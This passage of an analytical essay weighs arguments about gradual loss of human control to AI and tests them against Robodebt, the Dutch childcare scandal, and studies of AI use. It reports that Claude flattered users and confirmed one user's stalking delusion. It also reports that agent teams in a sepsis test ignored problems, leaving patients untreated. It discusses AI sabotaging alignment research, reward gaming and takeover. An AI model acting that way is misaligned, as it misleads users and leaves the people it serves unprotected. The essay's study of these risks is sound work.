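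Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. They write that the economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of the rentier state applies only to states that live on income from outside the domestic economy and need few citizens to help collect it. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and doesn't need to tax anyone. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike now.

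Wealth gives the owner of a large data centre good protection from the state, but gives little to someone with forty shares in it. Goldstein and Salib answer that ownership would spread if the government redistributed enough. The government would then depend on a broad group of citizens, giving it a reason to keep redistributing. The title of Kulveit's essay *Shell Games and Flinches* partly refers to reassurances of this sort, comparing them to the street con in which the pea is never under the cup you lift. In this case, wealth is supposed to protect people from the state, but they rely on the state to protect their wealth.

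A circular argument like this can still be sound, since democracy and widespread property have supported each other for a long time in many countries. Davidson wrote that after reading Kulveit and colleagues he still didn't see why the economy, culture and the state, which start out fairly good for people, wouldn't keep each other that way. A co-author of the paper replied that the feedback could easily run in the other direction, especially if people came to believe they should hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Neither side has shown how large a shock this mutual support could withstand.

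Goldstein and Salib have a second argument, which doesn't require widespread ownership. In selectorate theory, a leader stays in office by satisfying the smallest group whose support is enough to win. In a dictatorship, that group might be a few generals, whom the leader can buy off with palaces. In a democracy, the group is about half the voters, who are too numerous to bribe individually, so the leader gives them roads, schools and clean air. Even if a single company owned all the AI labour in the country, a majority could vote to seize it and share out the proceeds.

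To carry out that vote, though, somebody has to enter the company's buildings. If the courts, the tax office and the police all run on the company's software, the majority may win the election but be unable to enforce its decision. Goldstein and Salib consider whether elites might stop fearing revolt, and reply that new technology could also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons. That might well keep a government attentive to its citizens, but having to rely on it is alarming.

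### Leaders with honest advisers

Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence but doubts that everyone could. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the few dozen people who run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would have to lose it too. Each of them could ask a truthful AI assistant whether current policies will end with machines in charge. If the assistant said yes, they would have strong selfish reasons to change course and few others to persuade. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could sit in a bunker during the fiercest competition and afterwards control whatever their AI delegates had won.

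He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or power concentration. He still thinks the idea is useful because it shows how power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. An elite could simply let markets and cultural change take their course.

Kulveit replies that everybody could lose control even to AI that is aligned in a common sense of the word, meaning that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees with Davidson only if "aligned" means something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought harder. Davidson understood the distinction and still disagreed. He would worry much less about gradual loss of control than about AI that seeks power if AI resolved conflicts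 between its developer's wants about as well as a fairly competent person.

Kulveit also doubts that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation even now. The person nominally in charge is often more like its servant. A ministry's AI would work for the ministry, and a new minister who wanted to close half the departments might find that every briefing, forecast and draft bill made the closures look unwise. Davidson asked why the minister wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit had discussed a similar case, in which a government's AI answers personally to the president. That would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight it.

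Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. The co-author imagines someone reasoning, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and letting the AI do as it pleases after that. Once some people accept this, others have to do the same or lose their position sooner. Davidson objected that such leaders could hand over control to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author expects such an AI to perform much worse than the alternatives, so even if researchers solved alignment, competition could keep almost everyone from using the solution.

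Another reply asked why today's leaders so often choose bad advisers when good ones are available. Davidson partly conceded the point. He thought AI advisers were more likely to give too little warning of relative disempowerment, or of a future much worse than it could have been, than of everyone's death. This concession is important because relative disempowerment is the part of Kulveit and colleagues' account that depends least on what machines can do.

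### Would middling alignment last?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned for a long time. Badly misaligned AI would seize power, as in the older scenario of AI takeover, while well-aligned AI would look after people. But he doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for long. While the economy slowly drifted, people could have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, thinking over a hundred times as fast as humans. If those systems were aligned enough to make some progress, the next ones would be better at the work, and progress would compound. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the research, as in the takeover scenario, or they might just be collecting rewards for work that looked good. Davidson thinks people would probably notice if systems were only collecting rewards, because those systems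 wouldn't hide what they were doing.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough estimate from notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the other risks are. Someone who puts a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 20 percent would put this one at about 2 percent, which is a lot for the permanent loss of human control. The co-author complained that Davidson had set the bar too high by asking whether the risk was as plausible as the others, when it only had to be plausible enough to take seriously, and Davidson then qualified his summary.

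### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson then constructed the most convincing version he could of the opposing view. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and whoever uses them gains an advantage over whoever doesn't.

People then adjust their beliefs to fit what they are doing. They start to think it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on its own projects, even ones they consider worthless. *Successionism*, the view that AI may rightly take over from humanity, becomes popular because it makes AI users feel better about themselves. For the same reason, more people claim not to care about anything more than twenty years away. Most customers don't want to hear that humanity is losing its future, so most companies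 sell AI that plays down the danger but is accurate about anything customers can check. A few firms still sell more truthful systems, but most people see their warnings as a political attack.

Some careful people keep investing and remain wealthy for a while. To stay competitive, they too have to use AI that diverts over 99 percent of the value it produces to its own ends and gives them a tiny part. Many object and withdraw from business, while others change their principles so they can remain.

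The elites don't stop the loss of control because there are hundreds of them, scattered across companies and governments, and none expects to die. Verification is another obstacle. One country's AI can't trust another's without inspecting its code and training data, but the other country won't allow the inspection until it has verified that the inspecting AI won't pass on its secrets.

Davidson then asked whether this could happen even if researchers had solved alignment. Companies might know how to build truthful AI and decide not to, because such AI would make them look bad. They might deceive themselves about the decision, until even their own staff had no truthful system to consult. A truth-seeking minority could keep its share of the world's wealth, but that share might be under 1 percent, and the minority could be outvoted on how to use the rest.

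He found these replies more convincing than he'd expected and called the threat coherent, though he still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees would want honest answers for their own use. Culture often changes because an older generation dies, which wouldn't happen if people lived much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, after they leave their jobs and fall out of touch, and that AI could make people of any age lose influence in the same way.

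This scenario depends on culture changing people's wants faster than people can correct the culture. Davidson argued that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He pointed out that people with almost no money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, can influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that Musk remains exceptionally productive and powerful, so the bad ideas can't have harmed him much.

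Another commenter said that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no royalist was as funny. Advanced AI would make witty writing plentiful, the commenter argued. If friends of humanity paid for only 1 percent of what AI wrote, that might be enough to produce something just as entertaining, and people would probably prefer the writing that was friendly to them. The same commenter doubted that monarchs had drifted into irrelevance. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and their successors gave up the remaining powers without a fight because they knew what could happen. If that is the right precedent for AI, the loss of control will look much more like a takeover than a slow decline.

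### Revolt

Jedlička finds that the gradual accounts leave out the kind of bloodshed this commenter found in the history of kings. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe many feedback loops in which one harm makes another worse, but none in which a harm provokes a reaction that slows it down. People in these accounts watch their society change and do very little about it.

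People have resisted new technology before, sometimes by destroying it. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. This century, film and television writers have gone on strike over AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage AI by feeding it corrupted data. Jedlička expects more of this, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also cites reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat. People who feel that a system is managing them may resist it even if it manages them well.

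Jedlička also suggests that people could react to AI before the technology arrives. A prediction that AI will take over could frighten people into preventing it, the reverse of a bank run, in which customers' fear that a bank will fail makes it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to an expected breakthrough are strong enough to redirect AI development. Development would also differ between places, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. He therefore doubts that all of them would slide towards the same global and permanent loss of control.

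Voters in the United States were not close to a social singularity in October 2026. Hashim and colleagues cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which people could name any issue as the most important for their vote, and under 0.5 percent named AI or data centres. AI safety campaigners were running new advertisements almost daily and insisted that the subject would matter. The industry's view was that people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and Hashim and colleagues think the truth is somewhere between the two. A voter who names the cost of living may be thinking partly of AI, but the poll figure would surely be higher if people had already begun to mobilise against losing control.

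The accounts also contain more conflict than Jedlička allows. In the scenario Duvenaud describes in his interview with Wiblin, every politician promises to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, and voters get angrier each time the promise is broken. Politicians break it because a country that kept it would fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest once many people are out of work. Jedlička mentions that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to hold off a revolution, but considers the point underdeveloped. It may be, but it concerns whether a revolution would succeed, not just whether people would resist.

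Jedlička doesn't claim that public resistance would prevent the loss of control. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and he writes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. People whose jobs depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. He also allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, the people in revolt might face all the obstacles that a late reformer faces in Christiano's story, including institutions that no longer work without the systems they want to remove. His criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the loss of control would be smooth than to the claim that it would happen.

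### Decades to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products are separate stages, and there is a limit to how fast each can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

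They also reject the idea that technology determines its own future. In the world they predict, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but people and organisations remain mostly in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs. This matters for the participation constraint because if the wholesaler needed forty people to supervise its pricing and hiring systems, those people could strike. They would have little bargaining power if they only approved nine hundred prices in a morning, since a competitor could drop that step and save the salaries.

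Pointing out that change will be slow does not rebut accounts in which the loss of control already takes decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be completely different in kind from earlier ones such as electrification, which replaced muscle and candles but left people in the management jobs. Slowness does give people time to notice and respond. Davidson thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait for this reason, because people could study it while it was happening, with better AI to help them, whereas a coup or a takeover could be over before anyone could react. Waiting is riskier if Clarke is right that societies lose the skills and the competitors they would need to turn back.

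Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they were earlier too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as breaking into computers. But they think events have supported their expectation of continuity. Agents that misbehaved in 2026 were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their misbehavior, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan are now "cautiously optimistic" that methods of controlling AI can keep up with its abilities, given the right investment and policies.

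These incidents are much better evidence about sudden dangers than about gradual ones, because a hacked company knows that something has gone wrong. Nothing similar alerts a council that has stopped writing its own housing policy, and the council may be pleased with the result. The admission about precautions also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's original account, which depends on organisations choosing to keep control even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

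In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor stop their forecast at the world of advanced but controllable AI. They write that what comes after would be as hard to predict as computers were at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with that later period, so both papers could be right about the periods they cover.

### Could a handover be good?

Davidson also objects to the assumption that people ought to stay in charge, since they are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI were truly aligned with human interests and much better at governing, refusing to hand over decisions "could be a grave mistake". Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will come to see human decisions as inefficient or insecure. Davidson thinks this view would be reasonable, and compares it to not letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A handover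 could even give people more effective control, in that more of what they want would happen.

Kulveit asks whom such an AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, people end up approving its decisions without real power over them, and if it serves one leader, they get a dictator. Davidson answers that people with wealth, formal authority and truthful AI could insist on decisions good for them. They would be in a stronger position than a ten-year-old, who depends on the parents being kind.

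Duvenaud told Wiblin that existing people should keep control and then decide for themselves what kind of future to create, including one full of admirable new minds if they want it. He prefers this to judging in advance whether AI deserves to inherit the world. Wiblin pointed out that a future might be good even if no human had endorsed it, for instance if machines had experiences and preferences that mattered morally. Duvenaud thought it would be a strange corner case if humanity died out and its deepest wishes still came true. By default, he expects competition to favour "locust-like beings" that value growth for its own sake.

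Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. By doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, which needn't include human extinction. He would lower the figure to 5 or 10 percent if he valued a future of flourishing competition among unfamiliar beings. Someone who does value that future could therefore accept nearly all his predictions and be fairly cheerful about them.

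Goldstein and Salib raise a political problem with handing moral questions to a superintelligence, even one that could do millions of years of thinking in an hour. If it reached conclusions that most people rejected, society could force everyone to obey, which would be illiberal. Or the AI could argue for its conclusions in public like anyone else, but it might persuade very few people. The second arrangement would keep people in control, but it would hand little authority to the AI.

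### Advisers that can't see far ahead

Davidson's optimism requires extremely capable AI. He thinks leaders are safe because their AI assistants can predict where decades of competition will lead, and investors are safe because AI can find the industries of the future. According to the predictive version of the world-model objection, AI can do neither. The table shows which of the critics' protections would remain if that objection were correct.

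| Protection | What AI has to do | If AI foresees consequences badly |
|---|---|---|
| People live on investments | Pick assets in an economy unlike any before it | Savings fall behind, though rival investors have the same trouble |
| Honest advisers warn leaders | Predict the effects of policies over decades | Leaders get a false alarm or false comfort |
| AI researchers perfect alignment | Do original research that people can't easily check | Alignment may stay middling for a long time |
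| Voters tax and redistribute | Nothing, while officials obey elected governments | It still works |
| The public revolts | Nothing | It still works, and visible failures might provoke it |
| People supervise AI at work | Work reliably enough to be worth supervising | Supervisors have more to do and are harder to dismiss |

The world-model objection is hard to combine with Davidson's argument, because an AI too limited to foresee the results of its actions is also too limited to warn a president about them. An AI that can give that warning can probably do the president's planning as well. Jedlička's argument is much easier to combine with LeCun's, because people can riot against AI however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor take an intermediate position. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, but they still expect AI to advance a great deal.

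The worst case for people would be AI that is good enough to take over most decisions but too short-sighted to see where this leads. Like the tax office's model of monthly receipts, such an adviser could earn a minister's trust with accurate short-term forecasts, and the minister would then believe it when it said that nothing was going wrong. The AI in Davidson's own reconstruction is similar, accurate where customers can check it and falsely reassuring about the distant future, but for commercial reasons. Better foresight would correct the short-sightedness but not the commercial problem, because customers still wouldn't want to buy bad news.

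Researchers may be able to measure how far ahead AI can forecast. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, and others to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They can then measure the probability it assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, and use the results to improve a modern model's forecasts about 2035. Success would be evidence against the predictive version of the objection and would make Davidson's well-informed leaders more plausible.

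## Do institutions delegate to systems that understand little?

The world-model objection is reassuring only if organisations refuse to hand decisions to systems that understand too little to make them well. They might delegate anyway because a system is cheap or improves the numbers that managers watch. Governments handed decisions to such systems long before language models existed, and there is now some evidence about companies and individuals too.

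How much institutions delegate matters. A system gives *advice* if a person still makes the decision, as when software ranks job applicants for a manager. It handles *execution* if it carries out decisions, for example by sending the rejection letters. It has *final authority* if nobody can overrule its decisions. The law rarely gives software final authority, but a system can come close to it if the people it harms can't find anyone willing to intervene.

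### Dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI in the modern sense. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures from employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the software got from one to the other:

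1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. Compare the average with the income that the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they didn't under-report.
5. If they can't show this, demand repayment.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The software spreads the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It then counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary widely.

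The department had good reason to know this. In 2014, it compared debts it had calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned the same year that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

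Before Robodebt, compliance officers read the file, spoke to the recipient and asked employers for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three years and was meant to need as few staff as possible, according to passages from the Royal Commission's report in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the Australian legal magazine LSJ reports.

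Managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much it saved. A false debt counted as a saving just as a real one did, which is the proxy failure in Christiano's police example. A whistleblower said that staff weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients had already sent.

### Five years from warning to correction

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many complaints about the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix some of its problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the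 Cabinet proposal.

Correction finally came through lawyers and courts. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser, concluded that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The first legal warning had come five years earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who wrote that the Ombudsman, the administrative tribunal and two other oversight bodies had been ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

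*Accountability and justice*, which called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 of them and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some people went without food or took their own lives. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that claimants who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

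Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions, and it became clear that the promised savings would never arrive. The objection's prediction eventually came true, since a system that understood nothing produced bad results and the government abandoned it. But this took more than four years, and many people suffered in the meantime.

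### Dutch parents

People did more of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Software helped officials decide whom to investigate. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), found that government agencies had shared unsubstantiated risk scores and had used data in ways that violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

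Most of the rules that ruined families were outside the software. An earlier inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes three of them. Under the "all or nothing" approach, an error could cost parents the whole allowance. Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups and accepted that they would pursue some law-abiding parents. And parents whom officials judged to have shown malice or gross negligence couldn't arrange to repay in instalments. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that one couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

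Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, but the government treated the several hundred families in it as an isolated case. The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, changed its position. The remedy came six years after the first warning, even though the judges were human and had the files.

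Repairing the damage has been difficult too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had also compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. After years of mass decisions, the government apparently couldn't easily tell which parents it had wronged.

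The Dutch case is much weaker evidence about delegation than Robodebt, because parents picked by lottery would have faced the same repayments. It is better evidence about recovery, because it shows that human officials and judges can leave a bad rule in place for years even when they have the power to stop it.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

Both cases are famous because they went so badly, so they can't show how often institutions adopt bad systems. Plenty of agencies have presumably tried a program, found it useless and dropped it without an inquiry. But the two cases help to explain when a bad system survives. In both, the people who chose the system weren't harmed by its errors. Each wrongful debt made the agency's figures look better, and the people who received the demands were often too poor to fight them.

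By contrast, if the wholesaler of building materials lets software set prices and it misjudges the price of cement, customers go elsewhere and the owners find out within weeks. They may not find out if the same software screens job applicants badly, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have done. They are even less likely to suffer from a misleading letter to a legislator that wins them a bad law. So the safeguard the objection relies on protects people fairly well where errors quickly hurt whoever chose the system, but poorly where they hurt somebody else, as in welfare, policing and hiring.

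Robodebt shows that a system doesn't need to understand anything to take over work that trained officials used to do. A sceptic could reply that the scheme had little to do with losing control to machines, because officials gave ministers a scheme that promised the savings they wanted, and some officials hid its flaws. On this view, power moved from benefit recipients to the state, which looks more like power concentration than gradual disempowerment. I think the sceptic is right about who gained.

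The sceptic has a stronger case in arguing that institutions can recover from bad delegation. Australia could undo Robodebt because it still had people who knew how to calculate a debt by hand, courts that didn't depend on the department's software, and enough money to pay everyone back. Four years wasn't long enough for those skills to disappear. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them, and that the government consider creating a body to audit them. Publication would have helped a great deal with Robodebt, whose rule fits in five lines, but it would help much less with a language model, because nobody can read off the rules it follows.

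### What companies keep

Companies usually bear the losses from their own mistakes, so they should be choosier than a welfare agency about the systems they delegate to. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) examines how more than twenty companies, mostly large employers in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, experimented with generative AI. Google and a foundation funded the research, which relied mainly on interviews with managers, technical leaders and workers.

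Many of the companies were cautious at first. Legal departments banned ChatGPT from company networks, and manufacturers doubted that the tools could meet their quality standards. After about a year of generous budgets, finance departments began asking what the money had achieved. The projects that matured typically addressed a long-standing problem, combined generative AI with other technology, and often depended on advice from experts in the work. This pattern roughly fits the objection.

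But the companies often didn't know whether a tool was any good. Early on, many measured success by how many employees used it, which is another proxy. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for measuring the value of its employees' own uses of AI, and one manufacturer had given up measuring productivity gains because too many other things affected productivity. The companies treated subscriptions as an ordinary expense, like new laptops. A company can therefore keep an incompetent tool for a long time, as long as the tool is popular and doesn't cause an obvious disaster.

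Where companies did adopt AI, staff moved from doing a task to supervising it. Lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found, and some customer service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. The companies delegated the work but kept the final say. Armstrong and Shah compare this to the arrival of autopilots in the 1950s, and point out that supervising machines can be a skilled, well-paid job, as in a nuclear power station, or a tedious and badly paid one.

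The study found that the tools had no consistent effect on how much skill the work required. Some let novices do a job with less knowledge, while others needed supervisors who knew as much as before or more. Employers had a lot of freedom to choose between these arrangements. This is evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to make the same choice, but the study covers only about three years, and a company that chooses the more expensive arrangement may not be able to sustain it.

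Supervision also requires people to keep paying attention. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may make people pay less attention to each one, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills people need to supervise it. Both effects are plausible, and either would make human approval a formality.

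### Asking a chatbot what to do

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice bear the consequences themselves, so one might expect them to stop asking if the advice were bad. *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of whether they do stop, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

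The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project might wrongly believe that the forest on the site is scrubland. They might know it is a forest but let a chatbot talk them out of caring about it. Or they might care about the forest but send the planners a comment written by the chatbot that doesn't express their view.

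A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

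| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms: relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
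| The same: health care, and society and culture | About 5% each |
| The same: software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are therefore rare, and most use of Claude looks harmless by this measure. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

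The details matter more than the totals for the world-model objection. When Claude distorted a user's picture of reality, it was most often by agreeing with them. For example, it replied "CONFIRMED" to one user's theory that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them. The most common subject of these distortions was what an absent person thought or felt. In other conversations, users asked for romantic messages word for word, and Claude wrote them, said what time to send them, and estimated the chance that they would work. Claude had no good way to know any of this. People followed the advice anyway, and some later wrote that the messages they had sent weren't really them.

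So an AI can gain influence over someone's decisions just by sounding as if it can predict their results, even if it can't. Users seemed to like the riskier conversations, which got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Anthropic's competitors have the same incentive to please their users, and developers who train models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. The researchers also suggest that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer to someone.

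In conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't know the cause. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The main sample is also limited to a single week of one company's chatbot, with each conversation examined on its own.

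The study's definition also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is therefore not disempowered. By this standard, a hospital whose staff can no longer plan shifts by hand might not be disempowered either, until somebody had to switch off the system that plans them. Such losses of skill matter in the accounts of gradual loss of control.

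### Nine agents and a sepsis test

An organisation that replaced a whole department with AI would probably use a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the AI had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

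The researchers gave the AI two goals that it couldn't both achieve, to see which one it would give up. It had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which costs $1,445 per patient on average. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so even perfect software that stayed within it would miss half the cases.

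The study compared a lone agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Teams generally saved money but served patients worse. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so more capable models are neither reliably worse nor reliably better in teams.

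Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished software on real data and see what it did to patients. If they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else, because it lay outside the part they had been told to build. That can be sensible for each agent, since developers don't want an AI that rewrites other people's work uninvited. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anything.

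This result is a problem for the world-model objection. The same model made a more cautious choice when it worked alone, so the teams' failures can't be due simply to a lack of understanding, and a better world model might not fix them. The result is also a small laboratory example of structural risk, in which patients die even though each agent does its job. But it doesn't show what a hospital would do. The researchers designed the conflict between the goals, all five models came from one company, and a real hospital with only $1,000 per patient might not consider the single agent's choice right.

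Human organisations fail in a similar way. In Australia, one department ran the debt software while another held the legal advice against it. The first Dutch inquiry lists divided responsibility among several ministries as one of the excuses it heard for not helping parents. If AI teams have inherited this weakness, replacing officials with agents would speed up decisions without making anyone more responsible for them.

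### How much authority AI has now

Armstrong and Shah report that about half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026. Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions, are newer. CBS News names Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots among the assistants that technology companies now release almost daily. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. Fortune reported in December that Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. These agents carry out some of the work themselves, but setting one up is very different from trusting it with anything important.

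Governments mostly use AI for advice and drafting. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use it to help write speeches. Albania went further, at least in name. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would handle public tenders, partly to reduce corruption. The formal decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Unlike a human minister, Diella can't resign, testify or go to prison, and its title is little evidence of who decides which company gets a contract.

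Software companies have gone furthest in delegating real work to AI, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

| Case | What people handed over | Who could overrule it | How well that worked |
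|---|---|---|---|
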